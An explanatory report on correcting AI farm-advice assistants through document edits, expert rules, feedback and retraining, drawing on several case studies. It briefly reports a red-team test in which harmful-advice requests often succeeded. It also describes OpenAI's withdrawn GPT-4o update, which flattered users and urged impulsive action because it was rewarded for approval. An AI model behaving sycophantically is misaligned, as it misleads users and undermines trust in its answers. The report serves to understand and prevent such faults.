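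The last fault would occur if the model read the right guide and forecast but still concluded that the beans wouldn't have time. The team could have a small program add 70 days to 16 November and give the model the result, 25 January, so that the model has less to work out.

Another precaution is to restrict the assistant's sources. According to IFPRI's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026), the company behind an Indian voice service lets it answer only from verified university and government advisories, because a wrong pesticide dose could destroy a farmer's whole crop. This keeps out a good deal of bad advice, but if no university or ministry has published anything on planting beans in mid-November, the service can't answer questions about it until one does.

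### Finding faults at a financial platform

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant for a financial platform that diagnoses errors in a similar way. It searches a collection of common questions with approved answers and keeps 50 candidates. A second program, the reranker, compares each candidate with the customer's question and puts the best matches first. A language model then picks an entry, asks the customer for more detail or passes the conversation to a person.

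When a support agent takes over a conversation, her screen shows the question, the assistant's attempt and a list of candidate entries. Her marks determine the repair. If the right entry was on the list but ranked too low, her choice becomes a training example for the reranker. If a business rule misled the assistant, staff edit the rule's conditions. If the evidence was good but the model chose badly, the case becomes a training example for the model. If nothing on the list answers the question, staff improve the search or write a new entry. Before any correction goes live, the team replays past conversations with the change in place.

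The researchers used 309 past questions to see at which step the assistant missed the right entry. The search found it for 299 questions, it was among the 20 entries the model read for 294, and the model picked it for 251 (counts calculated from the reported percentages). Of the 58 errors, 10 came from the search, 5 from the cut-off at 20 entries, and 43 from the model choosing another entry when the right one was in its list. Replacing the model with GPT-4o improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

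Wu and colleagues conclude that the order of the entries was the main problem. The counts suggest that the final choice mattered at least as much, although a better order may also make that choice easier. Their test on 200 new conversations is consistent with this. Retraining the reranker raised the share of fully correct conversations from 86.5% to 88.5%, retraining the model that makes the final choice raised it to 90.5%, and doing both raised it to 92.5%. These gains amount to only four to twelve conversations, and the researchers do not claim that they are statistically significant.

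All 309 questions had a correct entry on file, so this diagnosis could not detect missing documents. Missing documents might well be the most common fault at a farm service during a flood.

Editing the instructions also helped. In an earlier trial on 200 conversations, the share that were fully correct rose from 79% to 83% after the first edit, which was about matching questions directly to entries. The second edit added one more correct conversation and the third added none. The team tested its edits on the same conversations it had used to write them, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

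After the launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of 1,508 conversations with the new system correct, compared with 79% of the same number with the old one. Customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have asked different things, so the repairs may not explain the whole gap. The results all come from one company, and the researchers have not yet fully tested the business rules or how well the assistant judges when to ask for more detail.

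### What improved GPT-5's answers at iShamba

The most striking reported gain in farm advice comes from iShamba, the Kenyan service where researchers had analysed questions from women for bias. Ng'ang'a and Grossi report that refinement raised GPT-5's satisfactory answers from 62% to 83%, and its average accuracy score from 1.53 to 1.95 out of 2. They call the improved version the "RLHF model". Researchers normally use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to mean a process in which people score or compare answers, and further training adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more of what they prefer.

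The abstract of the working paper, *Towards Inclusive, Contextual, and Balanced Agricultural Advisories* (Nganga, Grossi and Wanjau, 2025), gives "a 27% increase in satisfactory answers". This doesn't match the presentation, where the rise from 62% to 83% is 21 percentage points, or 34%. The accuracy score did rise by 27% (0.42 ÷ 1.53), so the abstract's figure may be the accuracy gain applied to the wrong measure, though it could also refer to a different comparison.

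It is also unclear what kind of change produced the gain. The abstract lists prompt optimisation (rewriting the instructions), expert review and RLHF together. *Mind the gap*, an account by CGIAR, the international network of farm research centres behind the project, describes both "refining GPT-5 outputs" and refining a model based on GPT-5. The abstract, the presentation and the CGIAR account do not mention any change to GPT-5's parameters. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Nganga and colleagues dated their paper 25 September, which left less than two months for the whole project. The team may have trained the model in that time, but it is at least as plausible that experts scored the answers and the team rewrote the instructions until the scores improved, which would not be RLHF in the usual sense.

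The project combined several changes, so its overall scores can't be used to tell how much each one contributed. This matters to any service that wants to copy the result, because a small team can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, whereas training takes longer and needs more data.

The scores suggest that correcting more facts would not have fixed most of the answers that were still unsatisfactory. An answer counted as satisfactory if it scored 1 or 2 on all four of the study's dimensions, so 17% of the refined answers scored 0 on at least one. If each answer received a whole number from 0 to 2, an average accuracy of 1.95 means that at most 2.5% scored 0 for accuracy, so at least 14.5% failed only on other dimensions. The presentation says that farmers who reviewed ten AI-written advisories asked for simple language and local examples, which are reasonable places to look first.

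### Replacing passages without retraining

A correction to a document can take effect almost at once. Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *KrishokTech*, describe an assistant for Bengali-speaking farmers that keeps about 2,100 passages of official Bangladeshi guidance in an index outside the language model. To test updates, they removed ten passages and put them back. Rebuilding the index took a median of 0.2 seconds on a laptop, and the search then returned the same top five passages as before for all 400 test questions.

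This shows that staff can update the index without changing the model. But the ten passages were already in the collection, and the researchers had picked them because they ranked highly. The test doesn't show whether the search would find a new passage on an unfamiliar subject or whether that passage would be right, both of which a correction to the Embu calendar would require.

A search can fail because the user's words don't match those in the documents. KrishokTech's safety check stops requests about dangerous chemicals, poisoning and similar crises. When the check recognised only formal English and Bengali, it stopped one of 85 such requests that the researchers had written in colloquial spellings or Latin letters. After they added a step that converts these spellings to standard terms, it stopped all 85. The researchers chose the spellings themselves, so farmers will use others. Still,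 when searches miss a guide, a few hours of adding local names for beans and late rain could help more than rewriting it.

KrishokTech also compares instructions with code. The researchers sent a language model 280 requests designed to obtain harmful advice, of which 147 succeeded under neutral instructions and 30 under protective ones. The safety check, which is code that runs before the model and doesn't depend on it, would have stopped 17 of those 30. Each request ran only once with each set of instructions, but the result suggests that a rule should be in code if breaking it could injure someone. Another piece of code removes pesticide doses that the official guidance doesn't support, though it doesn't check planting dates. It caught 114 of 118 wrong doses that the researchers had inserted and removed no doses from 38 correct answers.

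Reza and colleagues have not tested the assistant's effect on farmers' decisions or harvests.

### Rules proposed by experts

Most agronomists can't write code, and an engineer who turns their corrections into code may misunderstand them. *Agent Gym*, by Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud, describes a system that lets experts propose rules in ordinary language. In the working example, which processes invoices, the system leaves the original assistant unchanged and corrects its output afterwards.

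1. An expert looks at a case and describes what should have happened.
2. A language model turns this into a rule with exact conditions, such as a supplier's name and a range of amounts.
3. A program checks that the rule has the right format and applies to the case the expert was looking at. If it doesn't apply, the model broadens it.
4. The program tries the rule on a sample of other cases. If it applies to any by mistake, the model adds conditions to exclude them.
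5. After at most three rounds, the expert sees the rule, with a warning if it still affects other cases, and approves or rejects it.

Once a rule is active, a program checks whether its conditions hold, so the same case always gives the same result. The correction can be a fixed edit or a language model's rewrite of part of the output. The system saves a backup before every change and records who approved the change.

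The fourth step would be especially useful for a farm assistant. The instruction "Tell bean growers in Embu to wait" would have matched questions from dry Octobers in earlier years, and the editor might have added the missing condition after seeing those matches. The assistant would have to record crop, county and forecast as separate items, because these rules don't work reliably on a paragraph of advice.

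The checks establish that a rule applies to the intended case and to few or none of the others in the sample, but they don't guarantee that the rule is correct, as Omran and colleagues say they do. If a rule wrongly applies to 1% of cases, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those cases. Old cases are also a weak test for a flood rule if none of them comes from a flood. Checking where a rule applies also can't show that its advice, such as planting in mid-November, is good.

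A separate part of the system compares decisions with a rulebook. It reports a violation only if three independent checks by a language model agree. That reduces false alarms, but if the rulebook contains last year's calendar, last year's date will pass all three checks. The paper gives no accuracy results.

### Users' comments as stored facts

Intel tried a more automatic approach on a technical-support assistant. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes FLARE, a system that turns users' written comments into material the assistant can look up. A language model reads each comment together with the conversation and extracts a factual statement, a general guideline on how to answer, or both. For example, it turns "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" into a complete sentence naming the American president as of 2025. FLARE stores what the model extracts with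 a tidied version of the original question. When somebody asks a similar question, FLARE adds any stored fact to the passages the assistant's model reads and any guideline to that model's instructions.

On 30 questions about recent events, the average score given by a language model rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. The harder test used 210 comments that Intel's users wrote over the course of a year about answers they disliked. The researchers reworded the original questions to make 80 test questions. FLARE found relevant comments for 76 (95%), but the assistant used the comments in only 61% of its answers. In one case, the assistant listed model c even though it had a user's correction saying that the manufacturer used only models a and b.

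The right test is whether the answer changed. A team that checked only whether the search had found the correction would have counted that case as a success. The questions were also rewordings of ones whose answers users had already corrected, so the results provide little evidence about new problems.

FLARE also does not give more weight to recent comments or to those from experts. Pelc and colleagues acknowledge that outdated guidance can therefore resurface while a newer correction falls just below the similarity threshold. In a service for farmers, this could happen within days. A farmer might write "No, the rain has already started here", and the system could store this as a fact about when to plant beans. A farmer 300 kilometres away who asked the same question would then get an answer based on rain that fell elsewhere. An agronomist should approve such statements first, and a statement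 about rain needs a place and a date to be useful to other farmers.

### Corrections that conflict or pile up

The planting calendar gives the end of October as the deadline for planting beans, while the late-planting guide gives mid-November. Each date is right for a different season, and writing the season on both documents removes the apparent conflict. Without that label, a model that receives both may follow either one, or blend them into advice that neither supports. When two institutes recommend different spacing for the same beans in the same conditions, they do disagree, and an agronomist has to choose one recommendation and record why.

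FLARE has a language model merge conflicting comments. This saves time, but the model cannot independently check whether it rained in Embu last week. Until someone has checked, it would be better to keep both statements and tell the farmer that the advice is uncertain.

Rules also interfere with one another. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that could conflict, and 200 form 19,900. And if each of 50 rules wrongly applied to 1% of questions, independently of the others, 39% of questions would trigger at least one rule by mistake. Agent Gym limits these problems by letting at most one rule act on each part of the output and checking new rules for overlap with old ones. Staff can also switch a rule off without deleting it.

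Omran and colleagues recommend moving a correction into the assistant once it always applies, then retiring the rule. They also propose reviewing rules that haven't matched a case for a set period. They haven't automated either step, and their system doesn't yet track whether each rule's corrections turn out to be right. A farm service should be careful when reviewing unused rules, since a good rule for failed rains may go unused for years.

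Another danger is applying a local correction everywhere. Suppose 30 of the day's 300 questions about planting beans come from Embu. Farmers there should wait because of heavy rain, while farmers elsewhere should plant now. If the team changes the general bean calendar to "wait", it can correct at most 30 answers and may make as many as 270 others wrong.

### A place and a date for every entry

The late-planting advice could carry its own limits, as in this example.

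| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Plant beans that mature within 70 days |
| Place | Embu County |
| Conditions | Heavy rain has eased; rain forecast until 31 January |
| Valid | 16–22 November 2026 |
| Afterwards | Too late for beans; use the guide to other crops |
| Check early if | The forecast changes |
| Approved by | The agronomist's name and the date |

The end date follows from the advice, because 22 November is 70 days before the rain should stop. This leaves a window of one week, so an entry that spent three weeks in a review queue would expire before anyone saw it.

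Each entry should also specify what the assistant will say after it expires. If the assistant went back to the ordinary calendar on 23 November, it would correctly tell the farmer that it was too late for beans. But if the October advice to wait had expired during the downpour, the assistant would have followed the same calendar and wrongly told her to plant at once. If nobody can predict the right answer, the entry should point the assistant to a provisional one and trigger an alert to a reviewer.

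A program can use these fields to rank entries that fit the farmer's place and date higher, or to remove all the others before the model reads anything. Removal worked better in KrishokTech's tests on crops. In 146 of 400 searches, at least one of the top five passages was about another crop and didn't mention the right one. Telling the search program the right crop reduced that number to 121. Removing passages that mentioned only other crops reduced it to zero, as measured by the filter's own list of crop names. The researchers inspected 30 of the results by hand and found that four still contained something the list had missed, such as carrots or sweet potatoes.

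Place names would cause the same trouble. Runyenjes is a town in Embu County, and a filter without that information may discard the right advice for a farmer who gives only the name of her town. A county can also be too large a unit. Embu runs from the wet slopes of Mount Kenya down to much drier land, so one planting date is unlikely to suit all of it.

If the assistant doesn't know where the farmer is, it can ask before it searches. KrishokTech already asks for the crop when a farmer requests a treatment without naming one. In a test with 200 real questions, it did so in all 30 cases where the crop was missing and in none of the other 170. An assistant could similarly ask a bean grower where she is and whether her rain has come. Each extra question takes up her time, particularly on a voice service, so it makes sense to ask only when the answer would change the advice.

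### The labour of keeping documents current

If an agronomist needed three minutes to fill in these fields for each passage, labelling a collection the size of KrishokTech's would take 105 hours, or 13 working days. Starting with the passages that the assistant retrieves most often would shorten the first round, but rarely retrieved flood advice would then be among the last to be labelled.

Collis and colleagues report that the five groups in the AIEP initiative kept finding, checking and maintaining documents throughout development, even after building their collections. The groups had no central list of documents, so they relied on personal networks to find them. Private material often needed a formal agreement. Even when documents were free to use, qualified staff had to read them to keep out wrong or outdated advice. Most of the good, current material was in English, and translation couldn't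 make up for crops it didn't cover or advice that didn't suit the region.

The groups also duplicated much of each other's work. Collis and colleagues recommend a common collection that any service could use, and mention a project, GAIA, that is working towards one. If five services share a planting calendar, one agronomist can correct it for all of them. But a careless edit would also reach all five, so a shared collection needs stricter testing than a private one. Some organisations may not want to contribute, because their documents give them an advantage over competitors.

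Even with a common collection, each service would still have to supply its own short-lived local advice. Precision Development is building PaddyAI, which drafts advice for agronomists and service teams, not directly for farmers. It works from crop calendars and seasonal guidance that agronomists provide, so an agronomist who spots an outdated date in a draft can correct the calendar it came from before the advice reaches a farmer.

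## Retraining an assistant on flagged cases

Correcting the documents does not fix every fault. In the late-planting case, the model might read the right guide and still follow the ordinary calendar, or the search program might rank the guide 14th again when a farmer words her question differently. These behaviors come from training, and a team can change them by retraining the programs on cases that reviewers have flagged. But retraining can also worsen answers that nobody had complained about.

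### When retraining is worth its cost

After the late rains, the hypothetical service was giving bean growers 270 wrong answers a day about when to plant. If the team corrects the calendar within a day, the assistant gives about 270 more wrong answers. If the team retrains the model instead, and that takes three weeks, it gives about 5,670 more, and many farmers will have planted by then. The Embu entry on late planting was valid for only one week, so it would expire before the training finished. The model would then have learned outdated advice that had no end date to stop it from being used.

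Short-lived facts belong in documents and data feeds. Retraining suits behaviour that is right in every season, such as following a dated local entry over a general calendar when the two conflict, or asking where the farmer is. Digital Green's fine-tuning was partly of this kind because it taught models to cover more of the facts a farmer needs.

Retraining also takes more labour than editing a document. Suppose that an edit takes two hours and that a round of retraining takes 200 hours of labelling, training and testing. Retraining then saves labour only if it prevents more than 100 edits, and the risk of new errors raises that threshold. It will probably prevent enough edits only if a single pattern in the assistant's behaviour causes errors across many crops and districts.

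Switching to a better model might also fix the fault without any training. Zhao and colleagues, who built Airbnb's support assistant, trained several models on the same judgements from support agents and scored their answers for helpfulness from 0 to 1. Training raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.373 to 0.636, but that of one with 70 billion only from 0.632 to 0.644. The trained small model was therefore about as helpful as the untrained large one, which could save a busy service a lot of money. But it was still worse at citing the right documents, scoring 0.061 against the untrained large model's 0.105.

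### Turning flags into training data

A search program learns from questions paired with passages that answer them and with passages that look relevant but aren't. Reviewers supply both kinds when they check the passages an answer was based on. For the question "Is it too late to plant beans?", the two-page guide is a positive example and the ordinary calendar is a "hard negative", a passage that a reviewer has marked as irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues add easy negatives by taking random passages from other cases.

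The program scores each passage by its similarity to the question. Suppose the guide scores 2, the calendar 3 and a passage about goats 0. Training turns these scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which gives the guide 26% and the calendar 71%. It then adjusts the program's parameters to increase the guide's share. If the guide and the calendar swapped scores, the guide would have 71%.

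Airbnb's reranker has the simpler task of classifying one passage at a time as "relevant" or "not relevant" to the question. The probability it gives to "relevant" becomes that passage's score.

If the training example contains only the farmer's words, the search program learns to rank the calendar lower in every season, including ordinary ones. The example therefore also needs the date, the county and the recent rainfall.

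The answering model can learn from a correction in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the question, the retrieved passages and the golden answer, and makes the words of that answer more probable. Preference training uses two answers and a record of which one a reviewer judged better. When an agronomist rewrites a bad answer, her version can serve as the golden answer in fine-tuning and as the preferred answer over the assistant's original in preference training.

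### Direct preference optimisation

The usual form of RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant's answers score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly, without the separate model. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

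L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- L is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and θ stands for the parameters that training changes.
- x is the prompt, which here includes the farmer's question, the retrieved passages and the forecast.
- y_w is the answer the reviewer preferred (w for "winning"), and y_l is the one she rejected (l for "losing").
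- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y in reply to x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training.
- β is a positive number that the team chooses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
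- E is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

Suppose the reviewer preferred "wait" to "plant now". At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training then doubles the probability of "wait" and halves the probability of "plant now". With β at 0.5, the number inside σ becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.69. The value of σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

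The formula comes from an assumption about how people choose.

1. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a reviewer prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Equal rewards give a chance of 50%.
2. The best model maximises the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. KL divergence measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. It is the average of log(π_θ ÷ π_ref) over answers that the model in training writes.
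3. That best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Rearranging this gives r = β log(π_θ ÷ π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. Both answers reply to the same question, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.
5. Putting these rewards into step 1 gives the probability of the reviewer's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

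Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as effective as existing methods, including RLHF, in tests on summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the right answer. In the planting example, suppose the probability of "wait" falls to half its old value and that of "plant now" falls to an eighth. The gap between them widens exactly as much as before, so the loss is again 0.41, but the model is less likely to give the right answer than it was before training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, and that some researchers think the model then becomes more likely to write things absent from its training data. Because a falling loss is not enough to show that the model has improved, reviewers also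 need to read new answers from the trained model.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the pairs of answers that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. DPO doesn't account for how strongly the reviewer preferred one answer, or for how old the judgement is unless the team adds weights for age. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

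### Airbnb's trial

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole cycle, from collecting staff's judgements to retraining the models, in Airbnb's live customer support. Previously, staff had judged old conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and updating the models this way took three months. In the trial, 40 agents judged cases while serving US customers through a message channel that gives agents hours to reply. They judged more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 per agent per day. At that rate, reaching 5,000 takes less than 12 working days.

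For each case, the agent saw two suggested replies and recorded four kinds of judgement:

- which reply was better, and by how much;
- whether she used it, and why;
- whether the documents behind it were relevant;
- what information was missing.

The median time for each was roughly one to two minutes, so a typical case took about six minutes and a day's cases about an hour. Zhao and colleagues report that these agents stayed about as productive as those who didn't take part.

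Human experts and a language model then checked the judgements against the actual conversations. They agreed with 92% of the live judgements about whether documents were relevant, compared with 44% of the offline ones. They agreed with 83% of live and 64% of offline judgements about the preferred reply, and with 78% and 72% about whether the agent used the reply.

The team used the results to retrain the search program, the reranker and the answering model. It trained the answering model with ORPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. The search program selects 75 candidates from about 10,000 documents, and recall@75 is the share of all relevant documents that it includes in those 75. The reranker then picks eight of the candidates for the answering model, and precision@8 is the share of those eight that are relevant.

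| | Before | Trained on offline judgements | Trained on live judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation score | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies in 60% of cases and the old one's in 33%. Agents also adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions. The update cycle fell from three months to weeks, which may matter more than any of the scores for a service facing changed conditions.

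The live judgements account for only part of the improvement in scores. Offline judgements alone produced about half of the gain in recall and 60% of the gain in helpfulness. The test cases also came from the last tenth of the live data, so the live-trained models had been trained on cases collected with the same tool shortly before. The helpfulness score relies on automatic judges that agree with expert staff about 80% of the time. Citations remained poor even after training. Their score is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited, so 0.134 means the two lists had little in common.

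#### When to flag missing knowledge

The researchers also compared judgements that agents recorded immediately with those recorded after the conversation, in about 2,000 cases. For missing knowledge, checkers agreed with 76.5% of the immediate judgements and 63.9% of the delayed ones. Timing made no clear difference to the other three kinds of judgement, so Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing knowledge immediately, if the customer can wait, and leaving the rest until later.

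Each of these percentages averages the human checkers' figure with the language model's. The humans' agreement rose by 6.5 points, from 70.3% to 76.8%, while the language model's rose by 18.5, from 57.6% to 76.1%. The true benefit may therefore be closer to six points than to twelve. It would still be sensible for field officers to write down any local fact they rely on, such as which shop has seed, before the next farmer calls.

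#### Which judgements to train on

Before training, a language model removed judgements that seemed inconsistent with the conversation or the instructions. It discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search program and the reranker, and 34.5% of those for the answering model. Without this filter, recall@75 fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and the citation score fell from 0.131 to 0.112. Precision, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed.

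Without the filter, the scores for recall, precision and citations match those of the offline-trained system to three decimal places, which could be a copying error in the paper. If it isn't, live judgements gave no advantage on these measures until they were filtered. A farm service would need to inspect what such a filter removes, because an agronomist's "wait" may seem to contradict every planting guide on file.

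Training on the replies that agents clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109, so people can evidently like a reply with weaker sources. When the team kept only the preferred replies that agents had used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137.

Training on a mixture of old and new judgements improved precision@8 by 8% on older cases and by 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new judgements alone. The answering model was trained on equal parts of each, while the reranker did best with one part old to two parts new.

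The trial covered one company, one language and a short period, and all the researchers worked for Airbnb. They acknowledge that agents might tire of the extra work and might judge cases differently over a longer period. They report no outside shock during the trial. The results show that a company can update its assistant faster in ordinary conditions, but the trial did not test whether it could do so while a disaster was changing the questions and the right answers.

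### Forgetting and replay

Mixing old cases into the training data guards against forgetting, in which training on new examples makes a model worse at tasks it used to do well. A model's abilities share the same parameters, so a change that improves one answer can damage others. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that even brief training on a small data set is likely to cause forgetting. The damage can extend well beyond the new subject, and *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists weaker reasoning and compromised safety among the possible effects. For example, a farm model trained on flood questions might start recommending a pesticide that it used to warn against.

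The commonest defence, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), is replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training data. In its simplest form,

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on old examples,

where λ sets how much the old examples count. Replay is also easier to use than its rivals. *MSSR* (2026) points out that one alternative requires a reliable estimate of how much each of billions of parameters matters.

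A team that has lost the original training data can ask the model to produce a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a tiny model four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. Its accuracy did not drop when the researchers had it write examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and trained it on those examples too.

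The researchers then used about 200,000 examples to teach a Llama model with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had written earlier almost eliminated the losses on general-knowledge tests. But training it to reproduce text from another model's training collection caused more forgetting than using no replay. The same text did not cause this extra forgetting when the researchers used it only to keep the model's predictions from changing.

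Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). After that, the model could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. Small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them for a very long time. A service that chooses one to save money may therefore find it harder to update.

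A climate shock can make some old answers wrong, and replay preserves those along with the ones that are still right. These experiments don't cover that problem. If the old examples include "plant beans by the end of October", the model relearns that outdated date along with the correct pesticide doses. Before each round, the team has to remove examples that are no longer correct or add the conditions under which each answer holds.

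Models seem to forget less in on-policy training, where they learn from answers they have just written, than in supervised fine-tuning, where they copy answers someone else wrote. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that on-policy methods reached the same accuracy on a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, and that this divergence predicted how much a model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

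In July 2026, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* further weakened the case for reinforcement learning. It argues that because training applies the usual penalty for drifting only to the new questions, the penalty prevents forgetting only if those questions resemble the old ones. A penalty measured on flood questions might therefore do little to protect answers about goats.

### How far researchers have solved continual learning

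Continual learning means getting better at new things over time without losing what was useful before. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. One of its tests resembles a change to a planting calendar. The researchers collected facts that had changed between consecutive monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They updated the model with those facts, then measured its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, on them and on facts that had stayed the same.

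GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, learned the most new facts, but its score on them was only 0.24 in the last round, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from its own earlier version, did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, avoided this trade-off better than the other methods that changed parameters, but on the changed facts it averaged only 1.6 points above the untrained model.

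Another test produced almost the opposite ranking. The model learned to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days, a task with a very weak signal. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, while GRPO got worse as training went on. A service that used farmers' ratings as its reward might have the same problem, since those ratings are also a noisy measure of whether advice was right.

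Self-distillation's poor score on changed facts may not apply to the original method, because the comparison of eight methods used the model's previous version as the teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method using the same model as the teacher after it had seen an expert's example. That version learned new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning did and forgot much less.

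None of the eight methods looked up the edited Wikipedia article when asked the question, as an assistant with a knowledge base would. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) proposes a comparison closer to the choice between retraining an assistant and having it look facts up. One model is trained on 20 facts, one at a time, and tested after each on whether it can still use all the earlier ones. It is compared with the original model, which gets the relevant fact in its prompt. A farm service could run this check on 20 of its own corrections before paying for full retraining.

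The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests how well an assistant learns without any change to its parameters. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 jobs, each of which has five linked assignments. The assistant can keep notes and reusable procedures from one assignment to the next. In one job, a chip team needs a list of the bug fixes that affect its old processor design, and later assignments reuse that list in tests and customer notices.

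Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code did best among 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with a single attempt, and 47.7% when given feedback on each failure and a second attempt. With the second attempt, it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 jobs.

These figures understate the system's performance, because a failure ends the job and every later assignment also counts as failed. With feedback, the system passed 286 (76%) of the 378 assignments it reached. The exam's creators say they haven't compared these results with those of the same system when its notes are wiped before each job. Without that comparison, the scores don't separate skill at the work from learning from experience. For a farm service, the exam is better evidence about keeping corrections in notes than about retraining.

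Replay has made forgetting manageable when a team can specify which old answers should stay. The Wikipedia results suggest that updating changed facts without altering related ones is still an open problem, at least for a model of that size. Droughts and floods require that kind of update, which is another reason to store planting dates in documents.

### Testing an update before everyone gets it

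Retraining can affect any answer, so the regression test has to cover far more than the flagged cases. Suppose the old version answers 450 of 500 golden questions correctly and the new one 460. That gain could come from 30 answers that became right and 20 that became wrong. Reviewers should read those 20. If even one contains a dangerous pesticide dose, the team should hold the update back, whatever its overall score. Reviewers also need to update the golden answers about planting before the test.

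In a staged release, a small group of users gets the update while everyone else stays on the old version. If the hypothetical service starts with 5% of its traffic, the new version answers 500 questions a day. The reviewers could split their 400 daily reviews evenly between the two versions. If accuracy fell from 90% to 85% with the update, they would struggle to tell the drop from chance on the first day, but it would be fairly clear after four days.

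Rollback means returning to the previous version, so the team has to keep that version ready to run and store corrections to documents separately from the model. Otherwise, withdrawing a bad model during a flood could bring back the old planting calendar.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

OpenAI had a testing process of this kind in April 2025 and still had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

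To update a model, OpenAI first fine-tunes it on good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each new answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

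An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by 0.6 − w. It leads by 0.4 when w is 0.2, but training favours the flattering answer when w is above 0.6. Other changes that reduced the main signal's influence would have the same effect as raising w. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

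The update's scores on OpenAI's prepared test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. The company decided to trust the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

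The comparison had a weakness: its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would score well on them. Airbnb saw a milder version of this problem. Training on agents' preferences made replies seem more helpful but made their citations worse, which Airbnb noticed because it measured citations separately.

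OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which was the quickest way to reduce the harm until it could roll back the release. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

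- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, and improve its other tests and user comparisons.
- It would give more weight to experts who try the model by hand.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update before its release.
- It would check more carefully whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour.
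- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

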